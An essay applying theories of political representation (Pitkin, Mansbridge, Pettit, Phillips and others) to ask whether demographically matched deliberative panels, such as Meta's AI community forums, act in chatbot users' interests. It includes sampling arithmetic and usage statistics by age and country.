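# Whether Demographically Matched AI Panels Act for Users

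## What AI panels do and two ways they might represent users

An AI panel is a group of ordinary people who learn about a question concerning artificial intelligence, discuss it, and then give recommendations or ratings. The organiser, which may be a company, a public body or a research group, usually matches the panel to a country's population by age, sex, education and similar traits. AI companies have backed several such panels since 2023. The most frequent sponsor is Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, which says it invests in panels because its products should "represent the people who use them".

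In October 2023 Meta asked one of these panels whether companies should let people use chatbots for romantic relationships. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full the three proposals that members rated. One would have developers train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship. Another would let informed users use chatbots however they like, including for romance. The third would permit any legal use, whether or not users are informed. A reporter from the online magazine Democracy Technologies watched one small group discuss the question. The first speaker had no objection and mentioned the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another member found the idea creepy but added that it might do less harm than prostitution.

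If Meta had rewritten its chatbot's rules to fit the panel's ratings, in what sense would the new rules have been the users' own? The raters were adults from the general public, and only about 60% of them had used ChatGPT before the event. No chatbot user had chosen them to speak for users. They may have roughly resembled the users. They may also have had the users' good in mind, or just reported what they themselves found creepy. A panel could resemble users without looking after them, or the reverse.

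### How a deliberative poll runs

The 2023 panel was a deliberative poll, in which a sample of people answers a survey, learns about the subject, discusses it, questions experts and answers the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the format in the late 1980s, and organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin now directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, which runs the company-backed polls on AI.

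Meta looks for topics that are significant, pose a real dilemma, and reach beyond a single product. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics for the 2023 forum together with the Stanford researchers. The agenda then consisted of 38 written proposals, each with arguments for and against. Panel members rate the proposals on such a list but do not write them.

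Recruitment comes next. For the American part of the 2023 forum, for example, Chang and colleagues report that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 people in a baseline survey and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. Of these, 1,357 were interested. YouGov invited 968 of them and held back the other 389 as a control group, who answered the same surveys without deliberating. Of those invited, 393 took part, just under one in ten of the people in the baseline survey. To make joining easier, Meta offers help with devices, internet access and childcare to people who need it.

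In *The Academic debate*, Fishkin and Luskin define a deliberative poll as a survey of a random sample before and after deliberation. YouGov instead surveys people who signed up to answer surveys, and uses a method called raking to weight their answers so that the sample matches the population. Suppose women make up 45% of a panel but 51% of the adult population. Each woman's answers then count 51/45 = 1.13 times and each man's 49/55 = 0.89 times. Adjusting for education afterwards will slightly change the balance of the sexes, so the procedure cycles through the traits until all of them match at once.

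Before the discussions, members receive briefing materials. In 2023 these ran to about 50 pages and explained how chatbots work and what the proposals would do. An outside advisory committee checks the materials for balance and accuracy. For a 2025 forum on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), those checking the materials included two non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. The lab has recently added a chatbot that answers questions using only the briefing materials. More than half of the American members used it before a forum on AI glasses in November 2025 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

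Members then meet by video in groups of roughly eight to twelve. Software, rather than a human moderator, manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet members, steps in when someone is uncivil and moves the group from one proposal to the next. In 2023 each turn lasted at most 45 seconds. The reporter from Democracy Technologies saw small problems. Many people did not realise they could end their turn early, so the group sat in silence, and some members kept their cameras off and contributed nothing while the reporter was watching. There was still a good deal of substantive discussion.

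Near the end of a session, each group drafts questions for experts, who answer them in a plenary meeting of all the groups. The 2023 forum had six experts on its plenary panel, and the advisory committee supplied many of them. That gives the committee a good deal of influence, since it also approves what members read. The event took two sessions of about three hours each, one per day over a weekend.

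Afterwards the members answer the survey again. The researchers report the average rating of each proposal and the shares of members who favour it, oppose it, take a middle position or do not know. Chang and colleagues stress that an unchanged opinion is also a finding, because the member has kept it after hearing the case against it.

The control group answers the second survey as well, and its purpose is to separate the effect of deliberation from everything else that happened in the meantime. Write $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the panel's support for a proposal before and after, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the control group's. The estimated effect of deliberating is

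$$(P_2 - P_1) - (C_2 - C_1).$$

In a hypothetical case, support rises from 40% to 52% on the panel and from 41% to 45% in the control group. The panel moved 12 points, but about 4 of those would probably have come without deliberation, through the news or through answering the same questions twice. The estimated effect of deliberation is the other 8 points. A control group of this kind cannot show whether those 8 points brought the panel any closer to what is good for users.

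### How it differs from a survey and from a citizens' assembly

An ordinary survey stops after the first questionnaire. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* identifies the problem with this as "rational ignorance", meaning that one person's opinion counts for so little in a large public that few people have reason to study an issue or face its trade-offs. A deliberative poll gives a sample of people a reason to do both for a weekend. *Deliberative Polling*, from the British public participation charity Involve, describes the results as a guide to what the whole population would think if it had a similar chance to deliberate. The actual public has not read the briefing and may well disagree with the panel, as may the people who use the product every day.

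A citizens' assembly, the other well-known format, ends with recommendations that its members approve together. Snohomish County in Washington State held one on how local government should use AI. Forty randomly selected residents met over three weekends, considered more than 50 proposed recommendations and approved 35, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They spent over 1,000 hours in total, or more than 25 hours each on average, compared with about six for a member of Meta's 2023 forum.

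The assembly's members get more time and have to agree on a text. The poll's members don't have to agree, and there are many more of them, so their ratings can be used as statistics. If half of a purely random sample of 393 people favoured a proposal, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, compared with about 15 for a sample of 40. A poll can therefore base its claim to speak for others on its size, while an assembly has to rely more on the quality of its reasoning. But poll results are evidence of what similar people would think, and a company that wants to do right by its users needs more than that.

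### Standing for and acting for

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin worked out the difference in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), a study of how people use the word "represent". Her basic definition of representing is making someone who is absent present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists the four views of representation that Pitkin distinguished and the standard for judging a representative under each.

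- **Formalistic** representation is a matter of institutional position: how representatives come to hold it, and whether the people they represent can call them to account. It contains no standard for how well a representative behaves. One can ask only whether the representative holds the position legitimately, and whether the represented can impose sanctions or get a response. Chatbot users neither elect a company's panel nor have any power to dismiss it.
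- **Symbolic** representation depends on what the representative means to people, in the way that a flag or a monarch can represent a nation. The standard is acceptance. A panel would meet it if users regarded the panel as theirs.
- **Descriptive** representation is likeness. The standard is how accurately the representative resembles the represented, and a panel's tables of age, sex and education are evidence of exactly this.
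- **Substantive** representation is activity on other people's behalf. The standard is how far the outcomes that the representative promotes serve those people's best interests. Some theorists read "best interests" as the preferences people express, and others appeal to an objective standard.

In Pitkin's terms, to *stand for* people is to represent them by resembling or symbolising them. For AI panels, the relevant part is resemblance, so from here on "standing for" means descriptive representation. To *act for* people, which is substantive representation, is to act in their interest and in a way that responds to them. A person's interest is what is good for them, and it can differ from what they now say or choose. Pitkin argued that standing for people does not amount to acting for them.

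On the question about romance, a panel could stand for chatbot users without acting for them. It stands for them if it is like them in the ways that matter. It acts for them if it has taken account of what they want and the rule it favours is good for them, including those who already have a chatbot companion and would lose it under a friendship-only rule. A head count on the first morning of the forum could establish the likeness, but not whether the rule benefits users.

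### The company-backed polls since 2023

Before turning to AI, Meta ran a deliberative pilot on climate misinformation in 2022 and then a much larger forum on bullying in virtual worlds. The table lists the deliberative polls on AI that followed.

| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for how chatbots engage with users | Meta |
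| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How AI agents should interact with users and personalise their help | Meta |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How people should use AI agents, and with what safeguards | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 550 | Privacy and rules for AI glasses and other wearables | Meta |

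The totals overstate the size of each panel. Each country recruits its own sample, which deliberates separately, so the forum of 1,545 people was four polls of between 336 and 414 people. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives round figures of 300 Americans and 250 Indians, while the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab counts 319 Americans. The lab has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies taking part.

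Sponsors and researchers do not always describe panel members in the same way. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* attributes the feedback to "Meta's users", while Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the participants in the same event as samples of the general population in five countries. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, which announced the first industry-wide forum, refers both to what an informed public would like from AI and to what users want from agents. Most users of a popular product may well be ordinary members of the public, but it does not follow that most members of the public are users. On a question like chatbot romance, the people with most at stake could be a small minority of any national sample.

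### The question and the order of the checks

The demographic resemblance that organisers document is relevant evidence of whether a matched panel's recommendations track users' interests, but an assessor also needs several other kinds of evidence. It helps to gather them in an order where each step builds on the one before. The November 2025 forum on AI agents offers a recent case to test all these steps on.

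1. Decide who the users are and what would count as their interest. Without this, "the panel represents users" has no definite meaning to test.
2. Check whom the panel resembles, in opinions and experience of the product as well as in age or education.
3. Compare the recommendations with users' informed preferences, meaning what users would want once they had learned the relevant facts and heard the main arguments.
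4. Look at the discussions to see whether members reasoned on users' behalf or voiced their own tastes.
5. Test whether users are better off when a company does what the panel recommended. This is the most direct evidence of acting for users, and also the hardest to get, because the company has to change something first.

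## Why resembling users is not the same as acting for them

Comparing the panel's traits with the users' traits is not enough to show that the panel acts for them. The main reason to go further is Hanna Pitkin's argument in *The Concept of Representation*, which starts from likenesses in general, such as maps and portraits, and ends with what it takes to act for another person.

1. A likeness supplies information and does nothing with it. A map represents a city well enough for a visitor to find the station, but it takes no action on the city's behalf. An assembly that represents a nation only by mirroring it can inform people about the nation. Pitkin found "no room" in that idea for leadership, initiative or creative action.
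2. A likeness can be accurate, but it cannot be responsible. People can answer for what they have done, but not for being 45 or having a degree.
3. Any likeness keeps some traits and drops others. A street map leaves out the hills. A sample matched by age, sex and education leaves out religion, temperament and loneliness, and the idea of likeness contains no rule for choosing among them.
4. Acting for someone takes judgement, and imitation is no substitute. Pitkin imagines attending a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who has no head for figures. Jones would throw up his hands at the numbers and probably make the wrong decision. His representative has no duty to do the same.
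5. The representative has to use that judgement in the interest of the people represented, and in a way that responds to them. They have minds of their own, so their wishes will sometimes conflict with what the representative thinks best. A representative who overrides their wishes owes them an explanation in terms of their interest, and should not have to give one all the time.

Judgement and responsiveness pull against each other here. Theorists had long argued about whether representatives should follow their constituents' instructions or pursue their constituents' welfare as they see it. Pitkin's answer was that the meaning of representation sets only outer limits. Someone who merely carries out orders is not exercising judgement, and someone who never heeds the represented is not representing them, but there is plenty of room between the two. (Pitkin also discussed interests that belong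 to no particular person, which raise problems of their own.)

### How much of the argument applies to a panel

Unlike a map, panel members question experts, argue and change one another's minds. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge made this kind of objection to Pitkin in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), a qualified defence of representation by likeness. She finds it easy to imagine a random sample of Americans showing as much leadership and initiative as an average New England town meeting, and she thinks Pitkin drew too sharp a line between talking and governing. She seems right about what ordinary people are capable of.

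The format may still not let members act for users, since they only rate other people's proposals. Sutherland's *What Sortition Can and Cannot Do* argues for roughly this limit. It holds that citizens chosen for public office by lot (sortition) can serve only an "aggregative judgment role", in which they jointly judge what others put before them but don't take on the other work of a legislature. Whether or not that limit is right, the sponsor receives the average ratings as information and decides what to do. The claim that a likeness only informs is therefore mostly right about a poll's output, though it is wrong about the members' conduct.

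The point about responsibility changes more, because panel members do something and could in principle answer for it. In practice, they go home at the end of the weekend, and nobody has arranged for them to answer for what they did.

The problem of selecting which traits to represent applies here too. A panel member might be a woman of 60, a nurse, a widow and a heavy user of chatbots, and the organiser cannot know in advance which of these will shape her ratings. Mansbridge's test is that a group belongs in a discussion when its members could add something relevant to the decision, and needs votes in proportion to its numbers when its interests conflict with other people's. Left-handers don't need seats in every assembly, but they should be included in one that discusses the design of surgical instruments. By this test, a panel on chatbot romance needs people who have had such a relationship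 more than it needs an exact balance of education levels. Which traits matter on a given question is partly an empirical matter.

Panels might meet Pitkin's requirement of judgement in other people's interest, since their members may well think hard about what is good for users. But matching the census would not by itself make them do so, and it is not evidence that they did.

### What authority the members have

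The political theorist Mark Brown applied Pitkin's ideas to citizens' juries, consensus conferences, planning cells (a German format made up of several small panels) and deliberative polls. His *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation* (2006) divides democratic representation into five elements: authorisation, accountability, participation, expertise and resemblance. Panels do fairly well on expertise and resemblance but worse on authorisation and accountability, the elements that connect representatives to the people they speak for.

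Brown finds three ways a democracy authorises representatives. Voters elect them, elected officials appoint them, or a professional body certifies their expertise by published criteria. None of these covers panel members. Although random selection is impersonal and has something of the authority of science, according to Brown it gives members only "lay authority", which entitles them to contribute their own experience, insight and feeling to a discussion but not to act on behalf of others.

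Trial juries, whose members also come partly from a random draw, can make binding decisions because the law gives them that power. The law limits them to deciding matters of fact or, at most, applying existing law, so they cannot make new rules for everyone else.

A company's panel is further from public authority than the ones Brown had in mind. An elected parliament that sponsors a panel, as has happened in Denmark and the Netherlands, arguably lends it some of the parliament's own authority, but Meta has no such authority to lend. The selection is also less random, since YouGov draws on volunteers.

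Brown also says that panels represent people as trustees, because members form an informed judgement about the public interest. This is a little surprising, since a trustee acts for others, and Brown had just said that a panel has no authority to do that. The two claims are consistent only if the panel's judgement is advice, a contribution to a wider argument that other people will settle. A panel with no authority to decide anything might still give a company excellent advice about what is good for its users, just as someone who pulls a stranger out of the path of a car acts in the stranger's interest without authorisation. Brown's argument is about whether the panel should have the final say, and it doesn't address whether the panel's advice is good.

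Accountability is harder to set aside, because without it a mistake can go unnoticed. Brown describes a partial remedy, in which some panels have made symbolic contracts with lawmakers, who must either adopt the recommendations or explain publicly why they will not. If an AI company signed such a contract, it would owe the panel an explanation for ignoring its advice, but it would still owe users nothing if the panel's advice went against their wishes, which is the case Pitkin cared about.

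A defender of panels can also answer a narrow reading of Pitkin with her own view that political representation comes from the structure and working of a whole system, not from any one participant's action. Perhaps the panel, the company, journalists and regulators act for users together, though none of them does so alone. That is plausible, but anyone who argues it needs evidence about the whole system, including what the company did with the panel's advice.

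### Predicting users without responding to them

The philosopher Philip Pettit challenged the link between representation and responsiveness in *Representation, Responsive and Indicative* (2010). He distinguished two ways a representative's mind can match mine. A responsive representative thinks or decides something because I do, and would change course if I did. An indicative representative's mind is evidence of mine. If she favours a policy, I probably would too, because we are alike, even if she has never heard of me.

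One identical twin's blood group is excellent evidence of the other's, though neither twin has any influence over the other's blood. A well-drawn sample might be evidence of what the public would decide in the same way. If it is, letting the sample decide gives people roughly the decision they would have made themselves.

Pettit's distinction lets resemblance count as a form of representation, but it is less helpful on users' interests. One reason is that a representative who resembles us shares our weaknesses. Jones is bad with numbers, so his perfect indicative representative is someone equally bad with numbers, who will make the same mistakes. Similarly, if most users underestimate how attached they will become to a chatbot, a panel just like them will underestimate it too.

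Users may also change their minds after they have used a product for a year. A responsive representative would notice, but a panel that met in October 2023 is evidence only of what people thought then.

The last reason is that a sample is evidence about the population it came from. Suppose that 50 adults in every 1,000 have a chatbot companion, and that 45 of those 50 would reject a friendship-only rule even after a full briefing. Of the other 950, 600 would accept it. Total support is then 605 in 1,000, or 60.5%. A perfect panel would report that figure, even though 90% of the people who would lose a companion opposed the rule. The panel's result is evidence about adults in general and would match the views of companion users only by accident.

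### Choosing people who already want the right thing

For Pitkin, representatives owe explanations because their judgement might depart from what the people they represent want. But if they already share the same aims, there may be little need to monitor them. Mansbridge (2008) develops this idea in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*. In the more familiar sanctions model, the representative's interests conflict with the voters', so voters have to monitor and punish. In the selection model, voters put their effort into choosing well at the start. The selection model suits cases where future decisions are unpredictable, monitoring is difficult and representatives need freedom to adapt.

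According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the selection model works only if the representative already has her own reasons to do what the people she represents want. She must still explain to them what she did. In the fuller version of the model, she and the people she represents question each other to find out whether their aims still match.

A polling firm chooses the members of a company's panel by age, sex and education rather than by their aims. Afterwards, users and members have no way to question each other. The selection model can therefore support a matched panel only if we also assume that people who share the matched traits share aims on the question at hand.

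In a 1999 article, Mansbridge describes when something like that premise is most likely to hold. One case is when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that the issue is new to politics, candidates have taken no public position on it and parties have not organised around it. Voters then cannot choose by platform, so their best choice may be someone from a similar background, who will probably react to unexpected issues as they would. Her best example is from 1993, when Senator Jesse Helms attached to an unrelated bill an amendment renewing a design patent for the United Daughters of the Confederacy. The design included the Confederate flag, which had not been an active issue in national politics or in the home state of Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator. Moseley-Braun noticed the amendment, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes. Mansbridge thinks it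 would have passed unnoticed without her.

Questions about AI products often seem uncrystallised in this sense, so the argument should apply to AI panels to some degree. But Moseley-Braun noticed the flag because of her experience, and her visible traits were signs of that experience. Age and education are much weaker signs of whether someone has relied on a chatbot for company.

Mansbridge's other case is distrust. Where one group has long dominated another, people communicate more easily with a representative who has shared their experience. She cites data from Claudine Gay showing that Black constituents were more likely to contact a Black member of Congress than a white one. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and women legislators and found no such difference. The benefit depends on constituents having someone to contact, and users have no such contact with a panel. Users might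 still be more willing to trust the result, but Mansbridge sees a drawback in such trust, because likeness can lull voters into thinking that someone is looking after their interests. One Black member of Congress told the political scientist Carol Swain that such loyalty from voters meant "You don't have any vigilance about your performance." A company that describes a sample of the general population as its users could give those users similar false reassurance.

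The evidence that Mansbridge collects from American legislatures is mixed. In the 1970s New Hampshire had the highest share of women legislators of any state, but Irene Diamond found that most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers with little interest in a political career. Swain concluded that more Black members of Congress would not necessarily mean more representation of Black people's tangible interests. But Mansbridge is confident that having more women in office makes policy more responsive to most women's interests. In the studies she cites, party predicted legislators' positions on several feminist issues better than sex did, though sex had an independent effect. Likeness therefore seems to affect how legislators act, but less than shared commitments do.

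All of this concerns elected politicians. Mansbridge separates "selective" likeness, where a legislature includes more members of a group that it would otherwise under-represent, from "microcosmic" likeness, where the whole assembly is a sample of the population. She mainly defends selective likeness. A matched panel is microcosmic, and she says Pitkin aimed nearly all her criticism at that kind.

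### Being in the room

The political theorist Anne Phillips gives less weight to predicting what representatives will decide than to what they bring to the discussion. Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, contrasts a politics of ideas, in which fair representation means a fair share for each opinion, with a politics of presence, in which the people themselves must be present. She thinks a well-informed agricultural expert could represent farmers' interests, but finds it much less plausible that a well-informed man could represent women's perspectives, because a perspective belongs to people who see things from a particular position.

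Phillips adds that if representatives only carry out a programme that voters have already approved, it hardly matters who they are. The more freedom they have to use their own judgement, the more their life experience will affect what they decide. Panel members have no programme and no instructions, so their experience should matter a great deal. Phillips (2017) says the public needs a "rough correspondence" between the range of experiences in the electorate and the range among those who act and speak for it.

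But a panel can match the population and still leave most of its discussions without the relevant experience. Take a panel of 400 that splits into groups of ten, and suppose that 5% of its members, the same share as in the population, have a chatbot companion. If the organiser assigns groups at random, the chance that a group contains no such member is about

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

About 60% of the groups would discuss chatbot companions without anyone who has one, and only about 9% would include two or more people who do. Mansbridge argues that numbers matter because members of a minority may need other members present before they will voice an unpopular view, and others may need to hear the view more than once before they believe it is widely shared.

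Brown suggests caring less about exact proportions. An organiser who wants varied perspectives can include more people from small groups than their numbers warrant. In a poll, this loses little precision. If companion users made up 20% of the same panel, the share of discussion groups without one would fall to about 11%. The researchers could then restore the population's balance in the final figures by counting each companion user 0.25 times and everyone else about 1.19 times. The margin of error would be that of an unweighted panel of about 350 people instead of 400. A panel that deliberately resembles the public less during the discussion could therefore do more for users.

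Presence can also be justified without appealing to results. Phillips (2012), in *Representation and inclusion*, begins from the 1995 Beijing Declaration, which called for women's full and equal participation in decisions as well as an equal right to vote. If presence is a matter of equality, a group has a claim to seats whether or not its members serve anyone else's interests. Pitkin's argument does not weaken that claim. Equality is a good reason for a company to recruit widely, but it concerns fairness to those who might take part and does not ensure that their advice will benefit users.

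Some scholars would object to separating resemblance from acting on someone's behalf. Celis and Childs (2023) call for rejecting the separate conceptions of representation that others took from Pitkin, and for designing institutions that do right by women as a group. That may well be good advice for someone designing a parliament, but an assessor of AI panels has a practical reason to keep the conceptions apart. Resemblance is easier to document than benefit, so a company will usually have evidence of resemblance first, and readers may take it as evidence of benefit too.

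### What the public would think if it deliberated

In the passages that Brown quotes, James Fishkin defends the deliberative poll as a model of the public's informed opinion, and says that the sample's deliberations "stand for the deliberations of the whole". This defence does not require members to act for anyone. It is a good answer to the problem of Jones, because the company would be consulting a group of people like Jones who had spent a weekend learning to read accounts.

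*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting as someone's representative, which is a relation between two parties, from portraying someone as something, which has three terms: the portrayer, the person portrayed, and what they are portrayed as. A deliberative poll portrays the public as holding certain informed opinions. This portrait can be wrong if the sample differs from the public, or if the briefing was one-sided, so that the opinions are not really informed. Even a perfectly accurate portrait does not commit the company that paid for the poll to any action.

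Brown worries that if people take the portrait as a substitute, they will have little reason to deliberate themselves, because a poll will already have established what citizens would think after deliberating. Brown accepts that people can defer to an expert on facts without giving up their moral autonomy, but not that they can defer in the same way on moral judgements. Whether adults should be free to have a romance with a chatbot is at least partly a moral question.

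The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different difficulty in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) and earlier work. A panel's members mirror the public before they deliberate. Deliberation then refines their opinions, and the better it works, the less those opinions resemble the public's. An outsider who disagrees with the outcome cannot assume that she would have come to agree by taking part, because the panel usually remains divided and she does not know which side she would have ended up on.

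Suppose, for example, that 40% of the public and 40% of a panel support a rule at the start, and that the panel's support then rises to 65%. If no supporters became opponents, 25 of every 60 opponents, or 42%, changed their minds. The poll may be right that 65% of an informed public would support the rule, but an opponent who knows nothing else about herself should conclude that she would more likely than not still oppose it. If 5 of every 40 supporters had also switched sides, 30 of every 60 opponents would have changed their minds, and she would be equally likely to support or oppose the rule.

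Fishkin can accept most of this, because the members are supposed to end up different from the public. Lafont's main concern is whether citizens should have to defer to such a panel, and a company's choice of chatbot rules matters less than a law. But her objection also applies to the narrower question of users' interests. Organisers tend to assume that a panel that matches users at the start will still match them at the end, and it may not. Members with no experience of the product may have changed their minds for reasons that would not move people who use it every day, or one persuasive expert may have swayed them.

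### What would make members serve anyone else

Critics of random selection have mostly worried about competence, but Landa and Pevnick (2020) are more concerned with motive. In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, they object that people chosen by lot lack incentives to serve others. Such people have no election to win, whereas an elected politician who wants to keep the job has some reason to care what other people need.

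One member of a panel of 393 can move the average on a 0 to 10 scale by at most 10/393, or about 0.025 points. Even a member who worked hard to find out what would be best for users would barely affect the published result, so members have little reason to make the effort. Deliberative polls are meant to solve this problem, known as "rational ignorance". Their small groups probably help a good deal, because one person in ten can influence the discussion and most people want to seem reasonable to the other nine.

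The objection is stronger against a legislature than against an advisory panel, since Landa and Pevnick use elected representatives as their comparison. If Meta had not convened a panel, its own employees would presumably have written the rules, and they work for a company that profits when people use its products. Panel members have no such stake, and no career or donors to protect, so their lack of incentives could be an advantage over employees.

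Even without bad incentives, the outcome depends on whatever members happen to care about, which could be a serious weakness on some questions. A member who does not use chatbots loses nothing by voting to ban a use she finds creepy, and she will never have to explain her vote to the people who lose by it. Mansbridge's selection model would solve this if the members already cared about the right things, so the question is again whether matching by age, sex and education finds such people.

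### What a defender of resemblance must show

A defender therefore needs evidence that matching makes a panel's recommendations better for users. If a matched panel gives sensible advice, that might be due entirely to the briefing and the discussion. The most direct test would put a matched panel, an unmatched panel and a separate group of users through the same process, with the same materials and experts, and compare their recommendations.

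Suppose that 55% of those users end up supporting a proposal, along with 58% of the matched panel and 66% of the unmatched one. Matching has then cut the error from 11 points to 3. If both panels had finished at 58%, they would have tracked users well, but matching would have contributed nothing. With 400 people in each panel, the margin of error on the difference between them is nearly 7 points, and it grows once we account for members of the same group influencing one another. A gap of 8 points would therefore be only just convincing. The defender would want to see the gap repeated on several proposals, including some where users and non-users want different things.

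The defender would also have to show that the match holds for the users with most at stake, since a good average can hide a poor match for a small group. If the defender claims that the members' presence improved the discussion, there should be signs of it, such as members with relevant experience raising points that others then took into account. Even well-informed users can be wrong about what is good for them, so a close match with their considered opinions would still have to be backed by evidence of how users fare when the company follows the advice.

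## Deciding who the users are and what is in their interest

Before judging whether a panel acted for users, an assessor has to decide who the users are and what would be good for them. Both questions have several reasonable answers, and a recommendation that serves users under one answer can fail them under another.

### Users compared with the adult population

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, according to a survey of 5,119 people reported in Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). The rate was 66% among adults under 30 and 23% among those 65 and over.

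An organiser who wants a panel to look like users needs to work out from these figures what share of users each age group makes up. About 20% of American adults are under 30, 33% are 30 to 49, 24% are 50 to 64 and 23% are older. Chatbot users under 30 therefore make up about 0.20 × 66% = 13.2% of all adults. Chatbot users of all ages make up 48.7%, so under-30s are 13.2/48.7 = 27% of chatbot users. The table gives the results of the same calculation using Pew's figures for daily use and for two products, Meta AI and Character.AI (a service on which people talk to invented characters). Pew rounds its rates to whole percentages, so the Character.AI column is very rough.

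| Age | All adults | Chatbot users | Daily chatbot users | Meta AI users | Character.AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 27% | 26% | 20% | 49% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 41% | 48% | 41% | 35% |
| 50–64 | 24% | 21% | 19% | 23% | 8% |
| 65+ | 23% | 11% | 7% | 17% | 8% |

A panel that matches the adult population would be fairly close in age to Meta AI's adult users but much older than Character.AI's. People aged 50 and over would fill 47% of the panel's seats. They make up about 40% of Meta AI's adult users, but only about 16% of Character.AI's.

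The gap also changes over time. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT use rose from 18% of adults in 2023 to 44% in 2026, and from 4% to 19% among over-65s, although Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026. By the same arithmetic, under-50s fell from about 77% of ChatGPT's adult users to about 70%. A panel can therefore come to resemble the users more closely even if the organiser changes nothing.

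Counting messages instead of people makes the user base look younger. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported that users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in a 2025 ChatGPT study that excluded minors. Older users are catching up, but under-35s still sent the largest share of messages in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

Interests belong to people, so on most questions each user should probably count once, however many messages they send. But someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day has more at stake in its behaviour than someone who asks it for a recipe once a month. Light users also tend to become heavier ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

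Differences between countries are harder for a panel to handle. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and more than half of its active users write mainly in a language other than English. Use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia. Harvard (2025) reported that the economist David Deming, a co-author of the 2025 study, no longer saw a big difference in usage between people in Brazil and the United States. Both November 2025 forums recruited only in India and the United States. However closely each country's sample matched its census, the two samples together could not resemble this user base.

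Even within one country, the number of people who count as users can vary widely with the definition. In the United States, 4% of adults told Pew Research Center that they ever use chatbots for companionship. In Britain, 33% of the adults in a 2025 trial had used AI in the past year for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 4% did so daily. A representative panel of 300 would contain about 12 companion users by the American figure and about 99 by the broader British one. The two countries may differ, but the breadth of the question probably explains most of the gap.

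People can also use AI without choosing to. About 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above search results, more than use chatbots. A definition of users should therefore specify the product, the purpose and how often someone must use it to count as a user.

### Why a panel of adults cannot stand for minors

American children seem to use chatbots more than adults do. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used a chatbot. The figure was 77% among those aged 16 and 17, higher than Pew's figure for any group of adults. There are about 38 million Americans aged 9 to 17 and about 267 million adults, so if the two surveys are comparable, roughly one chatbot user in six is a child.

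Many of these children use AI for personal matters. Of those who use it, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group said they sometimes feel AI understands them better than most people do. The figures are lower for narrower questions. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of those aged 13 to 17 had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. *Talking to machines*, a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion. Half of those who had used an assistant did so for personal or social reasons.

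Meta's 2023 forum consisted of adults, as national samples of this kind usually do. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of people under 18, because a group with no members stays at zero whatever the weight. The adults on the panel also have little relevant experience to draw on, since almost nobody over 25 had ChatGPT as a teenager.

Parents on the panel know their own children, but they may know less than they think about how their children use AI. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. Among chatbot users who had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, only 33% told a trusted adult.

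An adult panel can still act for minors. Its members can find out what is good for children and what children want, and make recommendations with both in mind. How much weight children's wishes deserve depends on their age. Pitkin assumes in her account of representation that the people represented are capable of action and judgement, which is true of most 17-year-olds and only partly true of a nine-year-old. A company could also convene a separate panel of teenagers, with their parents' consent, to stand for users their age. But OpenAI's published usage figures leave out under-18s, so an organiser who used them to design a panel would miss minors again.

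### Non-users and bystanders

Suppose a panel is considering a rule that AI companions must end a conversation after an hour and suggest calling a friend. One woman talks to a companion every evening. Her husband would like some of those evenings back, and their neighbour, who has never used a chatbot, finds this sad.

The woman is a user, and she would resent the rule, though it might do her good. Her husband is a bystander, someone affected by another person's use, and he would gain. The neighbour is a non-user and has nothing to lose from the rule. If all three sat on the panel, the rule would probably pass by two votes to one. A later comparison of users' and non-users' ratings addresses how far the two groups differ in real panels.

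The husband's gain may be an excellent reason for the rule, but it isn't evidence that the panel acted for users. A company might rightly decide that a benefit to families outweighs a loss to users, but it should then say so instead of describing the rule as what users want. An assessor can distinguish the two groups' interests by recording separate verdicts for users and families.

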